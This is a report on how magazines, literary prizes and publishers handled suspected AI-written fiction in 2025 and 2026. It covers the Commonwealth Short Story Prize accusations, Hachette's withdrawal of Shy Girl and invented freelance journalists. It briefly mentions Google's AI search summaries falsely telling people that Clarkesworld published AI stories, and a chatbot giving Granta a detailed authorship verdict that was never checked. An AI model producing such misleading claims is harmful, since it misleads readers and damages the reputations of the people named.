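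Partly generated stories are also harder to act on, because Clarke bans people only when he is certain, and there is more doubt about someone who wrote half a story than about someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer. Most of these authors are presumably rejected and flagged, but can keep submitting.

### Why not judge the stories on merit?

Soon after the closure, a poster in the message-board thread *Clarkesworld magazine no longer accepting submissions* asked why Clarke would weed out AI stories when some might be good. The poster thought he should weed out bad stories instead, using an AI to judge quality if there were too many to read. Clarke answers that AI-written stories aren't good enough and that the magazine doesn't want them anyway.

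Clarke's point about quality was strongest in 2023. Sheila Williams, the editor of Asimov's Science Fiction, recalls in the magazine's *Chat GPT and Me* (2024) that she wanted to reassure reporters that no experienced editor would mistake a ChatGPT story for a person's. By the summer of 2026, several science fiction magazines had published stories that they later concluded or strongly suspected were AI-written. Their editors had chosen these stories on merit over hundreds of others. Clarke says that none of the suspicious stories of 2025 had any chance of reaching the second round, but this is weak evidence about their quality, because he rejects every story he still suspects after reading it.

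The magazine's right to choose what it publishes doesn't depend on quality, so this part of Clarke's reply would still hold if models wrote better stories. A rule against AI is much harder to enforce than a rule against romances, though, because an editor can recognize a romance by reading it but can't always recognize an AI-drafted story that way. Burke adds that AI-generated writing may not qualify for copyright, in which case the magazine would have no rights to buy.

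Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, knowingly included an AI-generated story in its fall 2026 issue on how fiction imagines AI. According to Felapton (2026), in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making*, Clarkesworld called that decision the journal's own problem, but objected to the biography Daedalus had generated for the story's invented author, which mentioned Clarkesworld, Strange Horizons and another magazine, The Dark. Clarkesworld had faced a similar problem in 2025, when Google's AI search summaries told people that it published AI-generated stories.

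### How other fiction magazines enforce their rules

Most of the magazines that compete for the same stories also ban AI, but they check for it differently. Asimov's has almost the same rule as Clarkesworld and uses Clarke's filter. Uncanny Magazine rejects AI-written stories and bars authors who didn't disclose using AI, according to its submission guidelines.

Steffen reports in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* that Diabolical Plots received 1,797 submissions in one month and accepted 25. The magazine allows each author one story per window. Since 2023 it has asked authors to declare that they didn't use AI, and its contract has a matching clause. In 2025 it promised in return not to use generative AI to read submissions, edit, translate or write to authors.

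Declarations and per-author limits both depend on people being honest about who they are. *TTL's Statement on AI Generated Stories* (2026) announced in July that the magazine Translunar Travelers Lounge had removed a story it published in February. Its editors had concluded that the author broke their rules in several ways, including by submitting more than once in the same period under different pen names. *We Unknowingly Published AI Slop and We're Taking Accountability* explains that Solarpunk Magazine's March issue carried two stories by the same person, whom the editors had taken for two writers. *Statement from the Publisher re AI and Short Story authorship* (Wells, 2026) reported that in July the book publisher Flame Tree was investigating what appeared to be author fraud and AI use in its story collections, even though its authors sign licenses that forbid AI.

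Both magazines refuse to use detectors. Translunar Travelers Lounge cites an "unforgivably high" rate of false positives, which recent tests of Pangram don't support, and objects that companies trained the tools on pirated work. Solarpunk Magazine argues that it would be hypocritical to run authors' stories through AI while forbidding authors to use it. But it acknowledges that the publishers who first raised concerns about this author had used AI checkers. It took no action at first, then removed the stories after more evidence came in, including the author's refusal to discuss craft with editors or show notes and early drafts. A magazine that doesn't use detectors may therefore still benefit from other publishers' use of them.

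Asking for drafts doesn't work for every writer. In a comment on the Solarpunk Magazine statement, one writer said they plot and polish as they go, so they have no outline or early draft of a finished short story to show. Apex Book Company's *AI Statement* rules out both detectors and requests for drafts at Apex Magazine, which removed a suspected story from its site in 2026. The magazine plans to tighten its contract language, expand its internal reviews and talk to authors if suspicions arise after publication. Dealing with that one story took so much of the team's energy that the magazine's editor, Lesley Conner, questioned for the first time in 15 years whether the work was worth doing. In Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, she complains of feeling she has to treat every author as a suspect.

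Romie Stott, a poetry editor at Strange Horizons, refuses to read that way. The magazine asks authors to be honest and assumes they have been, and Stott would rather let some cheaters through than block people who belong there. If readers raise doubts about a poem, Stott might leave it up with a note, ask for revisions and a disclosure, take it down or ban the author. The magazine can pay as little as fifty dollars, so an undetected cheat gains little. Writers competing for the same few places may be less willing to accept some cheating.

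Extra Teeth (2026), a Scottish literary magazine, explained the opposite policy in November, before its December call for submissions. It bans both AI-generated and AI-edited work, partly because of the labor of reading submissions. Each two-week call brings in 600 to 1,000 submissions, and only three of the magazine's seven staff work regular hours, six a week each. At five minutes per submission, a first reading would take 50 to 83 hours, or three to five weeks of work for those three. The magazine pays two guest readers per issue to help, and doesn't want to spend that money on AI-generated stories. It also tells authors that they don't need AI to polish their work, because its editors prefer strange, flawed writing and will help improve it.

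Editors can be convinced that a contributor used AI and still hesitate to say so publicly. The Martello Journal's *We Got Hosed* (2026), published on December 3, apologizes for printing material that the editors are "very confident" came from a model. They had reexamined the contributor's work after an anonymous tip, and the contributor denied the allegation. The editors didn't name the person because they are not experts in AI writing and didn't think it was their place to act as judge and jury.

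## The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize: judging by drafts and trust

Clarke can reject a story he suspects without explanation, but organizers who have already announced a prize's winners have to answer suspicions in public. In May 2026, readers accused three of the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation, the intergovernmental body that runs the prize, refused to use a detector, spent a month examining the writers' drafts and cleared them all.

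### Five winners out of 7,806

The prize is free to enter and takes unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words from adult citizens of Commonwealth countries. Regional winners receive £2,500 and the overall winner £5,000. In 2026 there were 7,806 entries. The Free Press (2026) reports that these were cut to 200, then 25, then five. Readers who didn't know the authors' names made the first cuts. Five judges, one from each region, made the rest with the chair, the novelist Louise Doughty. The Foundation announced the regional winners on May 13, and the British literary magazine Granta published their stories online, as it had every year since 2012.

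On May 18 Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, posted on Bluesky that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, looked "100% AI generated". Pangram scored it 100% AI. The Argument reports that Pangram also labeled the Canada and Europe winner, "The Bastion's Shadow" by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, as AI-written, and the Asia winner, "Mehendi Nights" by Sharon Aruparayil of India, as substantially AI-written. Pangram labeled the winners from South Africa and New Zealand as human-written.

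Many readers thought the prose revealed AI use. The Caribbean judge had called Nazir's language "sublime", but the Booker Prize winner Marlon James mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." The Argument compared the flagged winners with the others. In the South African story, the narrator, a domestic worker, compares a word her employer uses to the cotton balls she stuffs into a bathroom jar, so readers learn about her life from the comparison. In the flagged stories, the similes had no connection to what followed.

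Other stylistic evidence was weaker. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) counted about 28 dashes in Nazir's 3,385 words, or one every 120 words, a rate many human writers exceed. James O'Sullivan, who writes about measuring literary style, saw several warning signs but added that Nazir might still have written the story, since formulaic fiction has won prizes before. The judge who had praised Nazir also came under suspicion because Pangram labeled her citation "AI-assisted". The citation is about 75 words long, and Pangram is less reliable on passages that short.

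### The writers' denials

All the accused writers denied the accusations. Nazir told The Observer that chronic health conditions keep him from typing at a desk for long, so he writes with speech-to-text software and makes few changes at a keyboard. According to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story*, he said he wrote six or seven drafts this way on his phone, refining each sentence. On the Foundation's results page, *Revisit the 2026 prize*, he traces the story to his childhood walks to school past rum shops full of cane workers. On LinkedIn he argued that detectors wrongly flag polished human prose.

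If his dictation software tidied transcripts with a language model, he could sincerely deny having used AI. But light tidying alone should not produce a score of 100%.

Nazir's critics also pointed out that he had praised language models in public, that his author photo appeared to be AI-modified, and that his first message to The Observer's reporter contained spelling mistakes that his story did not. These clues are weak, because people write messages carelessly and someone who likes chatbots may still write their own fiction. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* asks what would happen to Nazir's reputation if all of this turned out to be circumstantial and false.

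### How the Foundation cleared them

The Foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, responded on May 19. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, Farook (2026) wrote that the judges did not use AI checkers because giving unpublished work to one would raise concerns about consent and artistic ownership. All the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. Until there was a reliable method of detecting AI that also suited unpublished fiction, she wrote, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". Three days later she added that many finalists were new to public attention and that the Foundation had a duty of care toward them.

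The consent argument is reasonable for the thousands of unpublished entries, but it doesn't cover the five winners, because their stories were already on Granta's website and strangers had already scanned them. Farook's other reason was that detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. That's true, but it's a reason to combine a detector with other evidence.

The Foundation instead spent a month talking to the five regional winners about how they worked and examining their drafts, time-stamped files and notes. On June 22, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that after consulting the judges the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Her statement lists the kinds of evidence but doesn't describe what any writer's drafts contained, so outsiders also have to trust the conclusion. The Foundation was also investigating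 its own prize and relied partly on judges who had chosen the stories. Nazir won the overall prize on June 30 (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026), and Doughty called his story "original, poetic and deeply moving".

### Granta asks a chatbot, then leaves

Granta had no say over the winning stories or the jury. When the accusations spread, its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, had someone show the story to the chatbot Claude and ask whether it was AI-generated. According to Rausing (2026), Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It added that a character's morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land didn't fit the pattern, and that if the story had a human core, it was there.

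This was weak evidence in May, mostly because Granta asked about one story and had nothing to compare the answer with. If Claude gave the same verdict on half of all human-written prize stories, its answer would mean little. Granta could have tested Claude on winners from before ChatGPT, mixed with stories known to be written by a chatbot, and counted its mistakes. A newer model's answer would now deserve more weight, since the best chatbots matched Pangram in Desai and colleagues' test. Claude's explanation adds little, since a chatbot can give equally detailed reasons for a wrong verdict. The wording of the explanation also fits both a story that a chatbot drafted and one that a chatbot polished.

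Rausing wrote that the judges may have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that "perhaps we never will know". She also raised the possibility that the AI critique of these writers was biased, and kept the stories online while the Foundation investigated.

In June Granta's board decided to stop "external publishing partnerships", "for the sake of our own editorial integrity" (quoted in Scroll.in, 2026). The board objected to publishing work that Granta's editors hadn't chosen, and that objection would stand even if all five winners wrote every word themselves. The stories remain on Granta's website in what it calls the public interest. According to Brittle Paper (2026), an African literary site, the withdrawal showed that clearing the writers had not restored confidence across the industry. The decision will most hurt future regional winners, who did nothing wrong and will no longer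 appear in Granta.

### What drafts can and cannot prove

Another prize soon faced the same question and investigated it more thoroughly. In October 2026 Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that "The Blue Fighter", the story that won Zimbabwe's Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing, seemed to be AI-written. Pangram had flagged it. The trustees interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. They also hired an independent digital forensics investigator to analyze the drafts' metadata, the information a file stores about its own history. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the four Word documents represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing from April to June 2025. On November 11 the trustees confirmed the award. Kundizeza told the Associated Press that he was relieved and that the allegations had been unnecessary (Mutsaka,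 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

Such records are good evidence that somebody worked on a story over time, but weaker evidence of who composed the sentences. Someone could ask a chatbot for a story, type it out over several evenings, revise it by hand and have the chatbot invent early notes. If the 27 hours come from Word's editing timer, they measure roughly how long the files were open. Dates on a writer's own computer are also easier to alter than a version history stored by an online service.

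The content of drafts can reveal more than their dates. If a writer worked a story out on the page, the drafts usually show it, for example through an abandoned subplot or a clumsy sentence that was later fixed. A first draft that reads like the final one proves little, although some honest writers work that way. For a writer who dictates, audio recordings would be better evidence than any text file, if the software kept them.

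Suppose a prize investigates 100 accused writers, of whom 50 used a chatbot, and that 80% of the honest ones can show convincing drafts. How much the drafts prove depends on how many of the chatbot users can fake them:

| Chatbot users who can fake convincing drafts | Writers with drafts who are honest | Writers without drafts who are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
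| 60% | 40 of 70 (57%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

If drafts are hard to fake, they are useful evidence, though a prize that relied on them alone would still get a fifth of its cases wrong. If most chatbot users can fake them, a writer who shows drafts is only slightly more likely to be honest than not. In both cases, ten honest writers have no drafts to show. Faking will probably get easier, because a model that can write a prizewinning story can also write a plausible worse version of it.

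Interviews can help fill this gap. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches health humanities at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that when he judged medical residents' in-person presentations of case reports, some fell short of the written work. He suggests that people who can defend a text articulately probably wrote it. This test seems more convincing for case reports than for fiction. An author may be unable to explain why a sentence works, and someone who supervised a chatbot closely could discuss the plot at length. Interviews also favor confident speakers.

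### What a detector score would have added

A detector can be run without the author's cooperation or records. Investigators can also use it to test the common defense that this kind of prose simply looks machine-made. Readers ran Pangram on every winning story since 2012, and according to The Argument, it flagged one 2025 winner as substantially AI-written and none from earlier years. With five winners a year, about 65 stories from 2012 to 2024 went unflagged. If Pangram wrongly flagged 5% of stories in the style this prize rewards, the chance of no flags among 65 would be about 4%, and at 10% it would be about one in a thousand. The test is weakened because Granta put those stories online and Pangram may have trained on some of them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pangram routinely mistakes prizewinning Commonwealth prose for AI writing.

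Pangram doesn't separate AI-drafted text from heavily AI-edited text, so a writer who drafted a story alone and then had a chatbot rework every paragraph could show the Foundation real drafts and still score 100%. Farook found that AI did not "write" the stories, which may not rule out that kind of editing, although the shortlisted writers had said in May that they used no AI.

O'Sullivan recommends stylometry for comparing a suspect story with the author's older writing. The method counts how often an author uses common words such as "the" and "of" and treats the resulting profile as a kind of fingerprint. Nazir had published books before he won, so a comparison may be possible, though one short story is little text to analyze.

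Prize organisers can solve the consent problem simply by asking writers for permission to scan their stories. The Caine Prize's 2027 rules require a writer's agreement before anyone runs a story through a detector, according to *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools. The Commonwealth Foundation could have asked its 25 shortlisted writers for the same permission in April without sending the other 7,781 entries to anyone.

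### Does screening harm underserved writers?

Farook also told The Observer that the prize supports underserved communities and helps new writers find a voice. She asked what texts detectors train on, suggesting that they come from dominant cultures. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026), a Gambian writer shortlisted in 2020, also calls detectors biased, citing the 2023 research on people writing in English as a second language. Kejera objects that readers scanned earlier winners' stories without permission. The newer evidence on Pangram counts against a general bias, but nobody has tested Pangram on every variety of English spoken in the Commonwealth's 56 countries.

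An unbiased detector can still lead to unequal accusations if readers scan some prizes more eagerly than others. After the Caine Prize allegation, people on social media asked whether Black authors were being unfairly targeted. The article in The Atlantic had also cited stereotypes about African life as evidence of AI, though human writers often use them too. A related charge was that Nazir's story won because judges like formulaic postcolonial fiction, which a chatbot can easily imitate. Kejera reread every winner since 2012 to check. Most were literary stories with little plot, and they tended to get to the point within two paragraphs, which Kejera attributes to volunteer first readers having hundreds of stories to read. Otherwise they varied too much to call formulaic.

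The Argument replies that AI-written entries harm the new writers Farook wants to protect. The prize has one winner per region, so an AI-drafted story that wins the Caribbean prize takes it from another Caribbean writer, probably one early in a career. The prize also accepts entries in 13 languages, including Bengali and Samoan, and has the best of them translated, so writers in those languages don't need a chatbot to enter. A writer working in Hindi or Yoruba has to find a translator first, and a strict rule against AI translation would be harder on that writer.

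The timing of the check also affects how much harm it does. If the Foundation had privately questioned flagged finalists before announcing anything, an innocent writer would have faced only an unpleasant conversation. Nazir, DeMicoli and Aruparayil instead faced public accusations from around the world. But a prize that screens privately could drop a flagged writer without ever telling them why. The Foundation could avoid that by requiring its staff to hear from the writer before acting on a score.

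### The Martello Journal keeps the story and withholds the name

The Martello Journal apologized on December 3 for printing AI-generated material. It relied on detectors and got a much less sympathetic answer about process. On November 30 its editors received an anonymous email from people who said they were academics experienced in identifying AI writing. The senders had studied a contributor's prizewinning stories, poems and website, but not the piece in the journal. They ran the work through detectors, first on its own and then mixed with human writing, to see whether the software still picked out the suspect text.

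The editors repeated both tests on the piece they had published, using Pangram and a competitor, Winston, and both detectors flagged it every time. They considered it astronomically unlikely that two detectors with low error rates would be consistently wrong about one writer. This overstates the case, because a style that causes a false positive in one detector can cause one in another, and can do so in every piece by the same author. Agreement between the detectors is still stronger evidence than a single score.

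The contributor denied using AI to write the piece, had no notes or drafts to show, and suggested that a grammar checker might have caused the result. The contributor also asked the journal to withdraw the piece to avoid a public backlash. The editors refused because their guidelines had never banned AI, they didn't want to apply a rule retroactively, and they had not yet decided whether grammar checkers or AI translation should count as AI use. They also admitted that they had overlooked flaws because the piece appealed to their beliefs.

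Withholding the name protects someone who may be innocent, and the editors asked readers to leave the contributor alone if the name came out. But they revealed which issue the piece appeared in, so some suspicion now falls on every other writer in that issue. Withholding the name also gives no useful information to other editors who receive work from the same person.

### New rules for 2027

The Commonwealth prize's rules had the same gap as The Martello Journal's. Entrants had to confirm that a story was their own original work, but as Literary Hub pointed out, the entry rules did not restrict AI. An entrant who had used a chatbot to rework a draft could have argued in good faith that the story was original.

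The Foundation usually opens the prize in the autumn, but it has postponed the 2027 opening until January to review its processes, entry rules and submission guidelines (Commonwealth Foundation, *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). In June Farook said the Foundation had begun talks with other organizations about when literary prizes should use AI checkers. For now the Foundation still promises that people read every entry and that no AI system does, though it warns that this could change.

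The Caine Prize has already published an AI policy. Publishers must make an AI declaration for each story they submit, and shortlisted writers must make their own. AI-generated text is ineligible even if the author later rewrote it, and so are AI translations, but spelling and grammar tools are acceptable. The prize gives judges guidance on how to raise concerns and will publish its procedure for reviewing them. Entries close on January 25.

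## Shy Girl: a book publisher withdraws a novel

Three months before the Commonwealth Foundation cleared its winners, the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* after similar suspicions. It appears to be the first commercial novel from a major house to be pulled over evidence of AI use, according to The New York Times, which The Week quotes in *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*.

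### From Amazon's horror chart to Hachette

Ballard self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025. In it, a broke woman agrees to live as a rich man's pet, and he then holds her captive. In *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*, Dorn (2026) recounts that the book reached the top of Amazon's horror chart, but that by May a reader on Reddit was wondering whether it was "entirely AI written". Dorn also reports that it uses the word "sharp" more than 180 times. In *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, Wall reports that another Reddit user, who claimed to be a book editor, pointed to adjectives before almost every noun, constant similes and descriptions in lists of three.

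Wildfire, an imprint (publishing brand) within Hachette's British business, released the novel in the UK in November 2025 and sold about 1,800 print copies. Orbit, a Hachette imprint in the United States, bought the North American rights from Wildfire. Orbit planned an April 2026 edition with new chapters and an extra short story, according to Hachette Book Group's *Acquisition Announcement*.

In January 2026, accusations that the novel was AI-generated spread through a long Reddit post and a YouTube video of more than two hours. Hachette said nothing publicly until March, when The New York Times presented it with evidence. A day later, Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that Orbit had decided to cancel "prior to article" (Somers, 2026, *Hachette Cancels 'Shy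 Girl' For Being AI Generated*). That leaves open whether Orbit decided before the newspaper's questions.

### The freelance edit

Alexandra Alter reported in the Times that Pangram rated the full text 78% AI-generated. In extracts reposted by the blog Really Duck Soup (2026), Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, says he is very confident that the book is "largely A.I. generated, or very heavily A.I. assisted". The Times also ran passages through several detectors and found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives.

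Chance errors can't explain a score of 78% on a whole novel. An 80,000-word novel contains about 250 windows of 320 words, so a 78% score means about 195 were flagged. If Pangram wrongly flagged one window in 20, a human-written novel of that length would have about 12 flagged windows. The other flags must come from something that affects most of the book, whether AI drafting, AI editing or a style that Pangram consistently misclassifies.

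Ballard denies using AI. She told the Times that an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version had used it without her knowledge. When the YouTube video came out, she had said that she wrote the book alone and an associate then did a lot of editing and formatting, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. She declined to give details because she was pursuing legal action.

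Her account is compatible with the score, since heavy AI editing can also produce such a score, going by Spero's own description. It is harder to explain how she could read the edited novel without noticing that someone had reworded most of it, though she may have trusted the editor and checked only the plot.

Hachette could have tested her account by comparing the manuscript she sent to the editor, if she kept it, with the published text. It could also have scanned the chapters written for Orbit, which it presumably had by March. Her explanation would be more plausible if those chapters looked human and the older ones looked AI-written, provided the same person hadn't edited both.

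### The checks a novel normally passes

Most first novels reach a publisher through a literary agent. The agent chooses books that seem likely to succeed, takes the author through rounds of editing and then offers the manuscript to publishers. Two agents told Dorn they were seeing more AI-written submissions, and one sees no point in representing such work.

A commissioning editor at Wildfire bought *Shy Girl* directly from Ballard, without an agent, and its place on the Amazon chart had already shown that it would sell. Dorn adds that publishers now choose genre fiction partly for its familiar plot devices and its resemblance to earlier successes, qualities that chatbots can easily imitate. An editor looking for another book like *Nightbitch*, Rachel Yoder's novel about a woman who becomes a dog, may not treat a derivative story as a warning sign.

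Copy-editors check spelling, grammar and accuracy and aren't expected to establish who wrote a book, but a careful one would probably have queried 180 uses of "sharp". A publishing employee told Dorn anonymously that layoffs had mostly affected copy-editors and the managing editors who oversee a book's production. The employee thought that 10 or 15 years ago the largest publishers might have had the resources to catch Ballard's book. Publishers also now rely on agencies for developmental editing, which deals with plot and structure, so a book bought without an agent may not get that either.

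The last check is the contract, in which authors promise that their work is original. Hachette also asks them to disclose AI use. Ballard could have signed both statements honestly if her account is true, and had every reason to sign them anyway if it is false. Such a warranty settles who is liable after a problem emerges but does little to reveal one. The *Human Authored FAQ* from the Authors Guild, the largest American writers' organization, acknowledges that no publisher verifies these promises before signing.

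Orbit could also have checked the book when it bought the rights from Wildfire, a sister company, but it may have assumed that Wildfire had already done so.

### Buying a book that is already on sale

Publishers increasingly look for books that have already found readers. One agent told Dorn that colleagues were searching Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, for promising work. FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing* cites figures from the book-data firm Bowker showing that self-published titles rose from 2.5 million to 3.5 million in a year, compared with 642,000 from traditional publishers.

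A publisher that buys a self-published novel takes over a finished text, including any changes made by freelancers it never met. Its editors didn't see the drafts, so they may have no evidence of how the book was written if someone challenges its authorship. The book's earlier sales reduce the commercial risk but don't show who wrote it.

Readers who ask whether a book was written with AI leave a public record. According to Publishers Weekly, publishing consultant Thad McIlroy argued that it "strains credulity" to think nobody connected with the book at Hachette knew about the online discussions. After all, online chatter is the main reason publishers buy self-published books. Even an anonymous Reddit comment would have been a good reason to ask Ballard who had edited the novel and request the version from before that edit, while she could still answer privately. Such a comment doesn't prove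 anything, though, and popular authors attract false accusations.

### Withdrawal without published findings

Hachette's spokeswoman said the cancellation followed a lengthy and thorough analysis. She added that Hachette values human creativity and requires authors to vouch for the originality of what they submit. Hachette hasn't published the analysis, and news reports disagree about its outcome. The A.V. Club reported that the company had concluded that large portions of the novel were AI-generated, while Wall wrote that the company had made no definitive statement on the claims.

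Wall suggests that copyright may have been a large part of the decision. In the United States a work needs a human author to receive copyright, so Hachette might not have been able to stop others from copying AI-written parts of the novel. But UK law gives computer-generated works some protection, so copyright can't fully explain why Hachette also discontinued the British edition. The researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that Hachette was responding to market demand, since its concern followed complaints from readers.

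Ballard told the Times that her mental health was at an all-time low and her name was ruined. McIlroy wrote that Hachette "threw Mia Ballard under the bus" without giving her a chance to defend herself. Wall points out that the withdrawal looks like confirmation of guilt even if the publisher was only uncertain.

McIlroy also took the story to the Times, after learning of the Reddit discussion from an account executive at Pangram, according to SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*. The newsletter The Drey Dossier criticizes how the story reached the paper, because Pangram sells detection software and so had an interest in the scandal. Requarth (2026) makes a broader criticism in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, objecting that Spero publicly named individual writers although his company's own technical report discourages using its classifier as the sole judge of plagiarism.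 Requarth later corrected the article to say that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, but still opposed the public accusations.

Pangram's commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't undermine the whole case, because readers had raised doubts months before Pangram scanned the book. James Taranto of The Wall Street Journal reported another problem, that Pangram had scanned a copy from a piracy site. Hachette could have removed any doubt about that file by scanning its own copy.

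Hachette may have said little because Ballard was talking about legal action, and a publisher has no duty to keep selling a book it no longer trusts. But when it cancelled the novel, it could have said publicly that it had not determined who introduced any AI text. The two literary prizes that investigated their winners later in the year at least said what kinds of evidence they had examined.

### Contracts and conversations since March

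Many publishers' contracts still don't explicitly ban AI. Alter reports that they rely on the older promise that a work is original, which many people in the business now interpret as a ban on AI-generated text. An author who asked a chatbot to suggest an ending or polish a draft might interpret it differently. Large publishers are reluctant to forbid AI because authors use it for research and outlining, and because they want to use it themselves for marketing copy, audio narration and translation. In its guidance to authors, Hachette says it uses AI for "operational" tasks and not "creative" ones, and admits the distinction can be hard to define.

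A week after the cancellation, Publishers Weekly asked the five largest American publishers how they were responding, and only Penguin Random House replied. Its contracts require "original" work, and it has trained editorial staff to discuss the limits of AI use with authors and illustrators. These conversations may catch misunderstandings that a standard clause would miss, but they depend on authors telling the truth. The Washington Times reported that some publishers had detection measures, without naming any. Dorn asked more than 30 book editors how they handled AI-written submissions, and none would tell her.

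Hannah Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, wants everyone involved in a book, including the publisher, to be open about the tools they use. In *The 'Shy Girl' Fiasco Shows Why Trust in Writers Is Plummeting*, the novelist Bartz (2026) expects people to ask her, "Did you actually write this?" She opposes generative AI in creative writing but thinks most readers at least want its use disclosed.

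The *Shy Girl* dispute also points to a gap in publishers' contracts. Publishers could ask authors to name any freelancer who changed the text and to confirm what software that person used. This would take honest authors little effort, and it would have prompted the question Ballard says she never knew to ask.

### Marks for human-written books

Writers' organizations have also created marks that authors can put on their covers. The Authors Guild started its Human Authored program in January 2025 and later opened it to non-members. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, Literary Hub reported. The Society of Authors, the largest British writers' union, launched its own version on March 10, 2026, nine days before the Times published its article on Ballard. A British start-up, Books by People, runs an "Organic Literature Certification" with independent publishers, according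 to Travel Between the Pages' *Human Authored* (2026).

The Guild's mark means that people wrote all but a trivial amount of the text. Authors may accept corrections from a spelling or grammar checker, but may not let AI rewrite full sentences. They may brainstorm with a chatbot only at a very high level, and the Guild says using one to develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the program. The British scheme permits brainstorming, research and grammar checks, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The Guild certifies books of any age, but the British scheme's terms exclude older ones. Edwards (2026) says in *Proud to be a Human Author* that he can't use its logo on books he published before 2020.

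Before issuing its mark, the Guild checks the author's identity but not the book, relying instead on the author's signed promise about the writing. Non-members verify their identity through an outside company and pay $10 per title, while members were already verified when they joined. The Guild also limits how many new titles an author can register each year and lists certified books in a public database. An author who breaks the signed promise may be sued for breach of the license and trademark infringement, and the Guild has at least one person watching for misuse.

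The Guild defends this system by comparing it to publishing contracts, which also rely on the author's word and on liability for breaking it. The comparison is fair, but such a contract didn't prevent the dispute over *Shy Girl*. The mark could deter people who want to register hundreds of generated books under false names. It is less useful against an author with one successful novel who is willing to lie, or one who doesn't know that a freelancer used AI.

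### Amazon's disclosure rule

Self-published authors have no contract with a publisher, so the main rules they face come from Amazon. In September 2023 Amazon began requiring users of its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. It counts text created by an AI tool as AI-generated even if the author edits it substantially. If the author writes the text and uses AI to edit or improve it, Amazon calls it AI-assisted and requires no declaration.

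| How the author used AI | Can the book carry the Authors Guild mark? | Does Amazon's 2023 rule require disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | Yes | No |
| Developed the plot with a chatbot, then wrote the text | Against the spirit of the mark | No |
| Wrote the text, then had AI rewrite many sentences | No | No |
| Had AI write the text, then edited it | No | Yes |

Ballard's account fits the third row. Amazon's definitions would arguably not have required her to declare the edit even if she had known about it, so a publisher can't treat a missing declaration as evidence that people wrote every sentence. Shoppers didn't see the declarations when Amazon introduced the rule, and the Authors Guild is still campaigning for online retailers to require disclosure.

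In September 2023, Amazon also set an initial limit of three new titles a day. That stops people from uploading hundreds of books at once but still lets them publish more than 1,000 a year. Wall mentions Coral Hart, a romance author who boasted of using AI to write and self-publish 200 books under 21 pen names. Even if she had published them all in one year, she would have averaged fewer than four a week.

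## Magazine pitches: invented freelancers and The New Atlantis's ban

Hachette had a complete novel to examine, but magazine editors often commission an article from a pitch, a proposal of a few paragraphs that a freelancer sends before writing the piece. The editor has to guess whether a stranger will do the reporting, and do it honestly. A chatbot can now write a convincing pitch, and in several recent cases the sender had also invented or stolen a writer's identity.

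### Margaux Blanchard and Victoria Goldiee

In August 2025 Press Gazette, which covers the British news industry, reported that Wired, Business Insider and other outlets had removed articles by a freelancer who went by Margaux Blanchard. Most of the articles named people whose details Press Gazette could not verify. Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a new publication for long reporting, had raised the alarm after Blanchard offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a closed mining town in Colorado where people secretly trained in death investigation. The pitch was exactly what he wanted, according to The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news*, but the town did not exist.

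Wired had published Blanchard's story about couples who married inside online games such as Minecraft. Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that Wired became suspicious when Blanchard asked for an unusual method of payment. An editor then ran the story through two detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a person. Wired concluded otherwise after checking the story's details and exchanging more emails with the writer. In a statement that Talking Biz News reprinted, Wired admitted that the story had not had a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor, both of which first-time contributors should generally get. The Chicago tests showed that detectors varied widely in 2025, so the two results were weak evidence.

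A month later Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto online magazine The Local, asked freelancers for stories about the privatization of health care. The most promising pitch came from a Victoria Goldiee, who said she had written for three respected Canadian publications and had already interviewed several people, including the Toronto doctor Danielle Martin. After the magazine decided to commission her, Hune-Brown looked closely at her work. He found no trace of the Canadian articles, and Martin had never heard of her. On the phone, Goldiee told him that her personal assistant had talked to Martin. When he said that a professor she had quoted elsewhere denied speaking to her, she hung up.

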